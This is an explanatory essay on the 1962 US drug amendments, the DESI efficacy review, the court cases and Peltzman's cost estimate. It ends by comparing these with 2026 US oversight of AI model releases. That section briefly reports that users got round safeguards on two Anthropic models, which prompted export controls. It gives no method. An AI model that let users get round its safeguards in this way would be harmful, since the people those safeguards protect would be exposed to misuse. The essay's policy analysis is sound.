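|---|---|---|
| Condition for sale | An effective application | An approval of the application |
| Time limit for the FDA | 60 days, which it could extend to 180 | 180 days, or longer if the applicant agreed |
| If the FDA did nothing | The maker could sell | The maker could not sell |
| Grounds for refusal | Inadequate safety tests; results that did not show safety; poor manufacturing controls; too little information on safety | The same four, plus a lack of substantial evidence that the drug worked, and false or misleading labelling |
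| Appeal against a refusal | Federal district court | Federal court of appeals |
| Emergency suspension | None | Immediate, for an imminent hazard |
| Trials on people | An exemption for qualified experts, with no conditions in the Act on testing or consent | Consent, with exceptions; the government could also require animal tests, signed agreements and records |
| Reports after sale | None | The maker had to keep records and report to the FDA |

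### Approval in place of silence

Under the rewritten section 505, the FDA had 180 days from filing to either approve the application, if it found that none of the six grounds for refusal applied, or offer the applicant a hearing. In 1938 Congress had required officials to make a finding only if they wanted to stop a drug. Now they also had to make one before a drug could go on sale. But if the FDA found after a hearing that none of the grounds applied, it had to approve the drug.

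In the earlier example of an application filed on 1 March, the new deadline is 28 August, which is also the latest date to which the FDA could have postponed the application under the 1938 Act. If the FDA offers a hearing on that day, the maker has until 27 September to ask for one, and the hearing must start by 26 December unless both sides agree otherwise. The FDA must then decide within 90 days of the date it sets for final briefs. The dispute could easily last into the following spring, and the drug would stay off the market throughout.

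The Act set no consequence for a missed deadline. If the FDA did nothing by 28 August, the maker still could not sell the drug. Nor could it appeal under section 505, which covered only orders refusing or withdrawing approval. It could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which let federal courts compel agency action that had been unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. A court could order the FDA to decide, but the maker would still need approval before selling. Under the 1938 rule, the FDA lost its chance to refuse a drug if it missed the deadline. After 1962, a missed deadline meant lost sales for the maker, and patients could go without a useful drug.

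The FDA's new regulations, published in the Federal Register (1963) on 20 June, also gave it considerable control over when the 180 days began. An application that was incomplete on its face still did not count as filed, so the FDA could keep sending incomplete letters. The same rule now applied to applications with information "so inadequate that the application is clearly not approvable". Reviewers had already been sending the letter over weak studies as well as missing ones, and the new wording clearly authorized this. If a maker substantially amended a pending application, the FDA could treat it as a new one and restart the 180 days. The agency could also suggest that a firm withdraw an application that needed more evidence, and the period would restart when the firm resubmitted it.

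If the FDA intended to refuse an application, the statute required it to offer the applicant a hearing within 180 days, unless the applicant had agreed to a longer period. The regulations required only a letter within 180 days announcing that the FDA would offer a hearing. The applicant then had 30 days to withdraw the application, waive the hearing or agree to more time, and the formal offer came after that. The regulations therefore seem to have added a month that Congress had not allowed.

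A firm that disputed an incomplete letter could still file over protest. The FDA then had 30 days to approve the application or offer a hearing, half the time it had under the 1961 rule. But the drug no longer reached the market automatically if the agency missed the deadline. Reviewers also no longer needed the incomplete letter to keep a drug off the market, and the letter's main legal effect was to stop the 180 days from running.

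### Substantial evidence

The FDA now had to refuse an application unless there was substantial evidence that the drug would do what its maker claimed. It did not have to show that the drug was useless. This rule applied to every new drug, including harmless remedies for minor complaints, which reviewers had previously had no safety grounds to refuse.

Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations, by experts", and also specified the experts' qualifications and what the evidence had to show. Clinical investigations are studies of patients, so a maker could not prove its claim with animal results alone.

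Neither the Act nor the 1963 regulations said how many patients made an investigation adequate, but the FDA's new application form gives a better idea of what reviewers expected. For each patient, the maker had to report age, sex, condition, dose, other treatments, benefits and adverse effects, with an opinion on whether the drug had caused them. The FDA ordinarily wanted reports from more than one independent investigator. Some studies had to take place in the United States, unless the disease was too rare there to make testing practical.

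A well-controlled investigation compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take something else or nothing. Many people with insomnia sleep better after a week whatever they take, so a doctor who gives the new pill to every patient cannot tell how much it helped. If half the patients take a dummy pill instead, the difference between the groups measures the drug's effect. By requiring controls, Congress rejected the AMA's case against efficacy review. The form called for comparable records on any patients who served as controls but did not specify what kind of comparison was enough, which left much to the reviewers' judgement.

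The experts had to be qualified by scientific training and experience to evaluate the drug's effectiveness. The evidence was sufficient if they "could fairly and responsibly" conclude from it that the drug would have the claimed effect. As the Senate committee had intended, the word "could" meant that a maker did not have to show that most experts agreed. General agreement still mattered in deciding whether a drug was "new". A drug now escaped section 505 only if experts generally recognised it as effective as well as safe.

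A drug's maker had to prove the effect it claimed for the drug. For example, a firm that sold a pill to help adults fall asleep had to show that the pill did this under the conditions of use on its label. It did not have to show that the pill worked better than barbiturates, or that the benefit was worth the price. Reviewers could still compare a drug with its rivals when they judged safety.

A firm could reduce what it had to prove by claiming less for its drug, but it then had to keep to those claims. By signing the 1963 form, the firm agreed to recommend the drug in labelling and advertising only for the conditions of use in its application. To add a use later, it had to file a supplement and show that the drug worked for that use too.

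### Withdrawing a drug already on sale

Under the 1938 Act, the FDA needed much stronger evidence to act against a drug after its application took effect than before. In 1962 Congress narrowed this gap but did not close it. The FDA still had to withdraw a drug if the evidence showed it was unsafe, but Congress removed the limits on what kind of evidence counted. Animal deaths in a test by a standard method, which the 1938 wording had seemed to exclude, now clearly counted.

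The FDA also had to withdraw approval if new evidence, taken together with the original file, meant that the drug was "not shown to be safe". Suppose a firm wins approval for a painkiller after trials in 500 patients, and doctors later report liver failure in a dozen people who took it. The 1938 Act required the FDA to establish that the painkiller was unsafe, but under the new law it could withdraw approval if the reports left the drug's safety in doubt.

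The amendments also made lack of efficacy a ground for withdrawal, if new information, weighed with the old, showed that substantial evidence was missing. Congress delayed this rule for drugs whose applications had taken effect before the law passed. Approval still gave a maker some protection, because withdrawal for doubtful safety or efficacy required new information. An official could not withdraw a drug just by rereading the original file and deciding that the studies had been too weak.

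The FDA could also withdraw approval if a firm repeatedly failed to keep records or make reports, or did not correct poor manufacturing controls or misleading labelling within a reasonable time after a written warning.

The maker was entitled to notice and an opportunity for a hearing before the government withdrew an approval. But if there was an "imminent hazard to the public health", the government could suspend approval at once and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. Only the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, a member of the cabinet, or an acting Secretary could use this power, and Congress forbade the Secretary to delegate it. FDA officials who wanted an immediate suspension therefore had to persuade the Secretary or acting Secretary to order it.

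### Conditions on human trials

In 1938 Congress had covered human trials with one sentence, the investigational exemption. Section 103 now listed three conditions that the government could attach to the exemption by regulation:

1. Before testing a drug on people, the maker submitted reports of earlier tests, including tests on animals, that were adequate to justify the trial.
2. Each investigator signed an agreement to supervise the patients personally, or through investigators responsible to him, and not to pass the drug to anyone else for use on patients.
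3. The maker kept records of the trial and reported the results, so that the FDA could later judge the drug's safety and efficacy.

Congress made a fourth condition, consent, compulsory. Investigators had to certify to the maker that they would tell patients, or the patients' representatives, that the drug was experimental and obtain their consent. The rule also covered patients in control groups. An investigator could skip this step if he thought it was not feasible or, in his professional judgement, contrary to the patient's best interests. The first exception might plausibly cover an unconscious patient with no relative present. The second was much more open to abuse, because the doctor running the experiment decided whether it applied, and the Act did not require anyone to review the decision. The Act also did not specifically require doctors to explain a drug's known risks.

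The Act gave the government less control over trials than over sales. A trial could begin without the FDA's approval, and the Act set no waiting period after the maker submitted its animal results, though officials could object that the results did not justify the trial. Congress replaced notification with approval for sales, but for trials, which the FDA had often not been told about at all, it authorised something close to notification.

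The FDA published its trial regulations on 8 January 1963, almost four months before section 103 took effect. It could do this under its existing power to set conditions on the exemption. A maker now claimed the exemption by filing a Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug, and investigators signed statements for the maker.

The June regulations connected the trials to the later application for sale. According to the Federal Register, the maker had to list the name and address of every investigator who had received the drug, and explain why any of them had not reported. The FDA could refuse the application or withdraw an approval if an unexplained omission would bias its evaluation. The animal studies had to take account of the drug's intended users, such as infants, pregnant women or women who had not reached menopause. The maker also had to include what it knew about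 the drug's use abroad, with complete and accurate translations of foreign documents. The thalidomide application had raised problems on all of these points, which probably influenced the rules.

### Reports after sale

The 1962 law required the holder of an approved application to keep records of experience with the drug and report to the FDA. The 1963 regulations set different deadlines according to urgency:

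| Information | When the maker had to report it |
|---|---|
| Mix-ups with another product, contamination, significant deterioration, or batches that failed their specifications | Immediately |
| Unexpected side effects or injuries, or an unusual failure of the drug to work | Within 15 working days |
| Other studies, experience, labelling and advertising | Every three months in the first year, every six months in the second, then yearly |

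A side effect counted as unexpected if it had not appeared in the trials, or if it was more frequent or severe than the trials had indicated. The maker had to report it whether or not anyone had established that the drug caused it. This mattered for rare reactions because a single case seldom proves that the drug was responsible, and a firm could otherwise dismiss each one as a coincidence.

The reporting duty fell on makers, so a doctor who saw a bad reaction still did not have to tell anyone. But if a doctor wrote to the company, as Leslie Florence had written to Distillers about nerve damage, the company could no longer lawfully keep the letter to itself. FDA inspectors also gained access to records and files in prescription-drug factories, except for most financial, sales, pricing and personnel data and some research data. Failing to keep a required record or make a required report became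 an offence, and a court could order a firm to comply.

### Thalidomide under each change

The reversed default would have made the thalidomide review less precarious without changing its result. Merrell filed its application on 12 September 1960, so the 1962 law's 180-day review period would have ended on 11 March 1961. Kelsey had read Florence's letter by then, so the reviewers would have had evidence of nerve damage before their first deadline. If the FDA had been a day late in sending its first letter declaring the application incomplete, Merrell could have started selling Kevadon under the 1938 Act, but not under the 1962 law.

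Even with the longer period, the FDA might not have learned about the birth defects in time. If it had offered a hearing on 11 March and Merrell had accepted, the hearing would have had to start by 9 July unless both sides agreed to a later date. The FDA could have decided that autumn, before Grünenthal withdrew the drug in late November. It would then have had to base a refusal on the nerve damage and the missing data on pregnancy, which were probably enough.

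If Kevadon had already been on sale, the new suspension power would have let the Secretary stop sales as soon as Murray passed on the German news on 30 November 1961, without first offering Merrell a hearing.

The efficacy test would have given Kelsey a separate legal ground for objecting to the clinical reports. But thalidomide worked as a sedative, so Merrell could probably have met the test by comparing it with a placebo over a few weeks, and the outcome would still have depended on safety.

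The new controls on drug trials would have made the most difference. Under the 1962 law and the regulations that followed, every doctor who received tablets from Merrell would have had to sign an agreement, supervise the patients who took them and keep records. Unless their doctors used one of the exceptions, patients would also have known that the drug was experimental. Some would probably have refused it.

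With complete records of the trials, the FDA could have started warning doctors on 30 November 1961, nearly five months before it received the full list of their names. An earlier warning could have protected women who became pregnant during those months, but not those who had already taken thalidomide in early pregnancy.

It is less certain that the requirement for animal tests would have helped. Merrell's animal studies looked reassuring, so the requirement would have helped only if the FDA had insisted on tests in pregnant animals before the trials began. The Act also did not limit the number of doctors in a trial, so Merrell could still have recruited more than a thousand if it had met the other conditions. None of the three changes would have stopped people from bringing tablets from abroad.

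## Applying the efficacy rule, 1962 to the 1970s, and the dispute over its cost

The efficacy rule covered new applications from the day Kennedy signed the law, but thousands of drugs were already on sale without the evidence it required. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the Supreme Court counted 9,457 applications that had taken effect since 1938. The FDA had never formally approved any of them, so many drugs would have become unlawful immediately without the transitional rule that Congress included in section 107(c) of the Drug Amendments.

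### Older drugs under section 107(c)

Lutrexin is an example of a drug with an application. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold it for premature labour, threatened or repeated miscarriage, and painful periods. The FDA had told the firm that its studies were not controlled well enough to justify these claims, and had urged it not to recommend the drug for miscarriage. The FDA still let the application take effect in 1953, because the 1938 Act required evidence of safety but not of efficacy.

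On 10 October 1962 section 107(c) turned Lutrexin's effective application into an approved one, without any review. The FDA could withdraw the approval on other grounds, such as safety, but it had to wait until October 1964 to withdraw it for lack of substantial evidence that the drug worked. This protection covered only the uses already on the label. To add a new use in 1963, Hynson would first have had to prove that the drug worked for that use.

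Congress permanently exempted some other drugs from the efficacy rule, provided their composition and labelling stayed the same. To qualify, a drug had to have been on sale the day before the law passed, be generally recognised by experts as safe, and not be covered by an application already in effect. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the exemption would mainly help over-the-counter remedies made from old ingredients.

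Suppose a firm began selling a headache tablet of aspirin and caffeine in 1950 and never filed an application because experts already considered the mixture safe. After 1962 it could keep selling the tablet under the same label without proving that it relieved headaches. Daniel Friedman, the government's lawyer, told the U.S. Supreme Court that a new claim would change a drug's position. If a maker of plain aspirin put on the label that four tablets four times a day cured acne, he said, the FDA could consider whether they did. Kefauver had wanted no such exemption, and told the Senate that makers of existing over-the-counter remedies should also have to support their claims.

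Section 107(c) left unclear whether the efficacy rule covered me-too drugs, the copies that firms sold without applications of their own. USV Pharmaceutical, for example, had applications for seven of its citrus bioflavonoid products but sold two others without any. If such copies were exempt, the rule would not cover most of the prescription drugs on the market.

### The Drug Efficacy Study

The two-year grace period ended in 1964, but the FDA did not arrange a general review until 1966. According to *Regulatory Standards for Approval of Topical Dermatological Drug Products* (Braddy and Conner, 2020), it then commissioned the National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council, which advise the government on science, to evaluate the drugs that had come through the 1938 procedure.

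The Academy set up expert panels, each covering a class of drugs, and the FDA invited manufacturers to send the panels their best evidence. The panels rated each claim on a drug's label as effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective, so a drug sold for four conditions could receive four different ratings.

Hynson supported its claims for Lutrexin with a list of published articles, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel replied that the claims were inappropriate, or unwarranted without further documentation. USV had recommended bioflavonoids for conditions including bleeding, high blood pressure and ulcerative colitis. The panel on metabolic disorders called their use for fragile blood vessels unjustifiable.

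According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the panels assessed about 16,500 claims for 4,000 drugs and found that 70 per cent of the claims lacked substantial evidence. They judged only 434 drugs, about one in nine, effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* and the agency's answer to a congressional committee in FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* both give a lower total of just over 3,400 drugs. The Court's 4,000 may be a rounded estimate of all the drugs still on sale.

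The FDA's final decisions were less severe than the panels' ratings. By 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 undecided. The difference arose partly because a drug that lost three of its four claims could stay on sale for the fourth, and partly because firms could run new trials after a bad rating. Many of the 70 per cent of claims that failed may have been true, since makers had never had to test them properly. About a third of the products still failed after their makers had spent years able to look for evidence.

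### The 1970 regulations

Congress had required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" without saying what made a study well controlled. The FDA answered that question in regulations it issued in 1970. A study now needed a written plan, or protocol, that stated its objective and covered four matters:

- how the investigators chose suitable patients;
- how they observed the results and reduced bias;
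- how they compared the treatment with a control;
- how they analysed the results, including any statistical methods.

The regulations allowed investigators to compare a drug with any of four kinds of control: a placebo, no treatment, another drug known to work, or records of earlier patients. In a placebo trial of a pill for period pain, investigators might reduce bias by keeping everyone from knowing which women had the real pill until they had recorded the results. Records of earlier patients would be a poor control for period pain, which varies and often passes by itself, but a reasonable one for a disease that had nearly always been fatal.

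The drug also had to be standardised in strength, purity and dosage form, so that the results applied to the product on sale. Uncontrolled studies could support controlled ones but not establish a claim alone. The FDA would not consider isolated case reports. These rules excluded much of what firms had sent the panels, including Hynson's testimonial letter.

The FDA also used regulations to limit hearings. The statute entitled a firm to an opportunity for a hearing before the agency withdrew an approval, but the new rules required the firm to show in advance that it had at least some evidence of the required kind. If it had none, the FDA could withdraw the approval without a hearing, as it did with Cooper Laboratories' drug Protamide. According to *Cooper Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner, Federal Food and Drug Administration*, the two sides spent two years discussing how the firm might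 establish the drug's effectiveness, but Cooper added no evidence. On 25 August 1972 the FDA refused a hearing and withdrew the approval.

### The 1973 decisions

Drug makers challenged the FDA's approach in several lawsuits, and the Supreme Court decided four related cases in June 1973. Justice Douglas's opinions in the Hynson and USV cases settled most of the main questions in the government's favour.

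Hynson argued that the FDA could not withdraw Lutrexin's approval without a hearing. Douglas upheld the rule that let the agency refuse a hearing, because one could not help a firm that had no controlled study to present. He also doubted that the FDA could remove ineffective drugs as Congress intended if it had to hold a hearing on every drug the panels had questioned. Friedman had said that a full hearing on one drug could take three or four months. About 3,570 drugs had at least one unsupported claim, so hearings held one at a time would have taken nearly 900 years, even at three months each.

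Hynson nevertheless won its own hearing, because a majority of the justices thought the evidence it had submitted justified one. The FDA also could not safely skip a hearing if its regulations were too imprecise for it to determine from the firm's papers that the evidence failed. A federal appeals court later discussed this limit on the ruling in *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*.

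The firm also argued that Lutrexin was no longer a "new drug" because experts generally recognised it as effective, and it relied on doctors' testimony and published articles to show this. Douglas held that this recognition had to rest on substantial evidence too. Otherwise, a maker with no controlled trials could have avoided the efficacy rule by finding enough doctors who believed in its product, and Congress had rejected that kind of proof in 1962.

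Both companies also claimed the permanent exemption. Hynson said its application had stopped being effective once experts recognised Lutrexin as safe. USV said it had in effect withdrawn its applications in 1961, when it wrote to the FDA that it no longer considered the products new and stopped filing supplements. The FDA had advised USV that year that two of the products were not new drugs under their existing labels, which gave its claim some support. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both claims, holding that Congress had exempted only drugs that had never been subject to the new-drug rules. Firms had filed 43 applications for bioflavonoids and related compounds. Some of these applications were active and some were not, and Douglas saw no reason to think an application's status was related to whether the product worked.

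The ruling on copies affected the most products. A lower court had held that USV's copies were subject to the efficacy rule but that its competitors' copies were exempt. The justices found this needlessly discriminatory and held that the rule applied to every copy of a drug that had an application, whoever made the copy. In the Hynson case they allowed the FDA to settle the status of a drug and all its copies in one proceeding. Otherwise the agency might have spent months removing one company's version while the others stayed on sale. The FDA had announced in January 1968 that it would apply the panels' findings to copies, and it now had clear authority to do so.

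### Why old drugs took so long

Congress changed the law within three months of thalidomide reaching the news. Applying the efficacy rule to drugs already on sale took more than a decade for most products and is still not finished. In May 2026 the FDA published its final decision on a group of estrogen-androgen tablets whose original docket number dates from 1976. Five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines, and FDA policy allows drugs to stay on sale while their cases continue.

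Part of the delay was deliberate, because Congress gave makers two years to gather evidence. The size of the task also caused delay. The FDA had about 6,000 employees in 1973, who also covered food and cosmetics. Friedman told the U.S. Supreme Court that there were probably 200,000 over-the-counter drugs besides the prescription drugs, and the agency had only recently set up a procedure for reviewing them. According to RAPS, a membership organisation for regulatory professionals, the FDA never finished reviewing even the prescription drugs.

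Whether a drug could be sold during FDA review also affected its maker's incentives. Delay at the FDA now kept a new drug off the market, so its maker had a strong incentive to produce evidence quickly. An older drug stayed on sale until the FDA acted, much as under the 1938 Act, and its maker gained from each month of argument. Cooper sold Protamide through two years of discussions without producing a better study.

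Escalation here means a later change in law that adds a power to delay or refuse a product's release, or makes release depend on approval. Congress escalated from notification to approval in a single summer, but the change took full effect immediately only for products not yet on the market. For existing products, the government had to find experts, define the required evidence and win in court before it could apply the new standard widely.

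### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

In the same year as the Supreme Court decisions, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the amendments had harmed the people they were meant to protect. He started from a steep fall in the number of new drugs. He counted "new chemical entities", which contain a single active chemical never sold before, separately from other new products, most of which were combinations of existing drugs.

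| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

To estimate how many new chemical entities would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman built a model of the market before 1962. He assumed that firms wanted a certain number of drugs available, *N\**, which depended on how many prescriptions pharmacies had recently filled and how much people had spent on doctors. If firms had already developed *N* drugs, the number they introduced in a year would be

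*n* = *k*(*N\** − *N*)

where *k* is the share of the gap that firms closed each year. Using data for 1948 to 1962, he estimated *k* at about two-thirds. The model explained 80 per cent of the variation in those years. When he ran it forward, it predicted an average of 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962. The actual average was 16, and he attributed the whole difference of 25 to the amendments.

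The drop in new drugs mattered only if the missing ones would have been useful, so Peltzman estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay for a product and what they do pay. He compared the prices and market shares of drugs introduced in 1960–62 with those introduced in 1964–69. The surplus from one year's new chemical entities fell from $51.9 million a year to $9.9 million, a loss of $42 million. Since a drug goes on providing benefits, he treated this loss as recurring every year, permanently. Its present value at 10 per cent interest was $420 million for each year's missing drugs.

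He then looked for savings from the amendments. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, doctors should have prescribed the new drugs less as they learned how little the drugs did. But new chemical entities from 1960–62 had on average 8.3 per cent of the prescriptions in their categories one year after introduction, and the same share after four years. He estimated the waste on ineffective new drugs at only $0.4 million in the first year.

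After these adjustments he estimated the loss from reduced innovation at $300 million to $400 million a year, plus about $50 million because fewer new drugs competed with old ones on price. The net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5 billion Americans spent on prescription drugs each year.

### Whether the law caused the decline

Some of the decline came before the law. New chemical entities fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962, so a comparison that starts at the peak exaggerates the later drop. For example, according to an article on the Cato Institute's website, critics compared 50 new drugs a year in 1955–60 with 17 in 1965–70. Peltzman used a longer baseline, and his model accounted for the fall before 1962 and predicted a recovery that did not happen. But he fitted the model to only 15 years of data, which is not much data for an eight-year projection.

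The model also left out other possible causes. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that Peltzman had attributed the whole unexplained gap to regulation, and they listed several alternatives. FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt argued that earlier discoveries had left fewer opportunities for useful new drugs, and pointed to declines in England, France and Germany. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and that fewer drugs would have appeared even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly suggested that firms would have adopted more expensive safety tests anyway as toxicology improved.

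Britain offered a way to test these explanations, because it had similar drug companies but a very different regulatory system. William Wardell compared the two countries in his work on what critics came to call the American "drug lag". By his figures, which Peltzman reports, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If a worldwide shortage of research opportunities had been the only cause, the ratio should have stayed about the same.

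The comparison with Britain does not fully isolate the effect of the amendments. American doctors and firms may have reacted more strongly to thalidomide than British ones, although Britain had far more victims. On the other hand, Peltzman noted that many British drugs came from firms that also sold in the United States, so American rules may have reduced the British total too. The amendments probably caused a large part of the American decline, but his claim that they caused all of it goes beyond the evidence.

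### Whether patients lost more than they gained

Schmidt had first answered, in a 1974 speech, that the decline was an illusion because the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years and only the less useful ones had disappeared. Grabowski and colleagues replied that most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline, as did at least one of the FDA's own rankings. Drugs introduced in 1957–61 made up 20 per cent of prescription-drug sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5 per cent for those introduced in 1967–71. Sales are a weak measure of medical value, but the drop suggests that firms had stopped introducing some products that doctors would have used.

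Peltzman's own evidence gives Schmidt some support. Using the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, he counted the new chemical entities that the association's experts thought might be ineffective, or no better than a cheaper alternative. Their share fell from 20 per cent of the evaluated drugs from 1960–62 (16 of 80) to 10 per cent of those from 1964–70 (9 of 94). Peltzman thought this difference could be due to chance, and calculated that even on generous assumptions the money saved was much less than the value of the drugs lost.

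The weakest part of Peltzman's argument is the assumption that doctors and patients learn a drug's true value within four years of using it. Congress had required controlled trials because it did not trust ordinary experience to show this, and a useless drug can sell steadily for years. Bioflavonoids were still on sale long after the 1950s, until the FDA moved against them. A steady market share therefore does not show that a drug was effective. Peltzman also found that hospitals, which often had expert committees to choose their drugs, bought new chemical entities cautiously at first and used them about as much as other buyers after four years. But ordinary experience could mislead hospital doctors too.

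Peltzman's low estimate of waste need not conflict with the Academy's finding that 70 per cent of claims lacked support, because the two studies measured different things. The Academy's panels judged every claim for every kind of product, while Peltzman estimated how much money buyers had wasted on new chemical entities. He left out combination drugs because his data on them were too unreliable, although the medical association's experts were especially critical of those products. He also did not count any benefit from removing older drugs, a process that had hardly begun when he wrote. A patient who took a useless drug instead of an effective one could suffer harm much greater than the price of the prescription.

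Peltzman's estimate also left out the amendments' safety effects. He acknowledged that his method did not suit unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, though he argued in a longer study that including them would make the amendments look worse. Preventing one disaster on the scale of thalidomide, or delaying one major cure, could change the result considerably.

Studies of this kind had little influence at first. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes their reception among policy specialists as "exceedingly chilly". *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that consumers gained from easier entry for generic drugs after 2017, even though easier entry discouraged some innovation. It also finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. These findings support Peltzman's general point that delay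 can harm consumers, but they do not test his estimate for the 1960s.

Peltzman's figures also don't show what each part of the 1962 law cost. The law ended the 60-day rule for automatic effectiveness, added the efficacy test and allowed stricter control of trials, and Peltzman measured the combined effect. Larger trials probably accounted for much of the added expense, and firms would have had to run them to prove efficacy even if Congress had kept the 60-day rule.

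## US rules and bills on access to AI models in 2026, compared with the 1938 procedure

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a company to show an AI model to the government before releasing it. Federal testing arrangements let officials test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) if its developer agrees, but give them no power to delay or refuse its release. Several bills in Congress would go further. The one closest to the 1938 drug procedure would let the government hold a model back, but would allow its release if officials missed their deadline.

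### Voluntary testing and Executive Order 14409

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some models under voluntary agreements. Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models* lists five signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The center began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

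President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency responsible for code-breaking and electronic surveillance, would use this process to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days.

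The 30 days come before a developer releases a model to "trusted partners", who get it early and whom the government helps select. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October and gives the government access on 1 September. If NSA testers find on 20 September that the model can break into hospital networks, they can warn the developer and suggest which partners should have it first, but the order gives them no power to delay the 1 October release.

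Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this clause limits only what agencies can do under that section. Elsewhere the order preserves their authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used some of it.

### The restrictions of June 2026

In the same month, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the controls forced the company to remove public access to both. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. At the end of June, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

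*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the Anthropic measure as an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence to export a particular product. By this account, the department acted after researchers found that users could get round the models' safeguards. Export law can also affect customers in the United States, because giving a foreign national there access to controlled technology can count as an export. That may explain why Anthropic withdrew the models from the public altogether.

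Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued. On 4 August, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable oversight" (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The 60 days for setting up the voluntary framework had just ended, and the senators still had basic questions about how it would work.

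The government could therefore restrict a frontier model in practice without a law on releasing models. Similarly, the FDA had to rely on Elixir Sulfanilamide's misleading name to seize it in 1937. The request to OpenAI was weaker still because it was not binding, but a developer that had just seen a competitor lose public access to two models had good reason to comply.

### The American AI Security Act

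Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to write rules for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

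The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete the review, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency could extend this once, by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government did not finish the review in time.

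Suppose a developer gives the NSA everything it needs on 1 March. The review must end by 31 March, or by 30 April with the extension. Under the 1938 Act, a drug application filed on 1 March would also have taken effect on 30 April if the FDA had done nothing. If the NSA recommends on 20 April that the developer block requests for help with designing pathogens, the developer will generally have to do so before release. If the review is unfinished when the period ends, the developer may release the model without changes.

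Like the 1938 Act, the bill is therefore a notification rule with a refusal power, although its sponsor describes it as a mandatory review. The government can prevent a release only if it acts in time.

Under the 1938 procedure, the FDA could postpone an application for up to 180 days with a single letter. The bill would give the NSA at most 60 days, so a reviewer who needed three months to test a model for biological risks would not have enough time.

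In other ways the NSA's power might be greater than the FDA's was. To refuse a drug, the FDA had to offer a hearing, make findings and establish one of the four grounds in section 505. MeriTalk's report on Gottheimer's bill mentions no hearing, list of grounds or right of appeal. Unless the Commerce Department's rules added these protections, the NSA could hold up a model by recommending something that its developer would not or could not do.

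Who carries the burden of proof depends on what counts as a recommendation. If the NSA may recommend only specific safeguards, it must allow a model's release once the developer has added them. If it may recommend that a developer wait until someone has shown the model to be safe, the developer carries the burden, as a drug maker did before sale under the 1938 Act. The difference matters most when the NSA suspects a danger that its tests neither confirm nor rule out.

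### Whether the NSA could stop the clock

MeriTalk describes nothing in Gottheimer's bill like the incomplete letter, which the FDA used to keep the sixty days from running out. The 1938 Act did not mention such letters either; the FDA created them by regulation. The bill would leave the Commerce Department to write the rules, so the department could try something similar.

The easiest way to lengthen the review would be to start the 30 days only when the NSA had received all the required information. Suppose the developer in the example gives access on 1 March but leaves out the results of its own biological tests. On 30 March the NSA writes that the submission is incomplete. The developer sends the results on 10 April, so the NSA gains 40 days without using any formal power to delay. The review can now last until 10 May, or 9 June with the extension.

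The NSA might not need an incomplete letter, however. If it can recommend further tests, it can finish its review on time and still keep the model off the market until the developer has run them. Such a recommendation would do more than the letter, because the NSA would have met its deadline and the default in the developer's favour would no longer apply.

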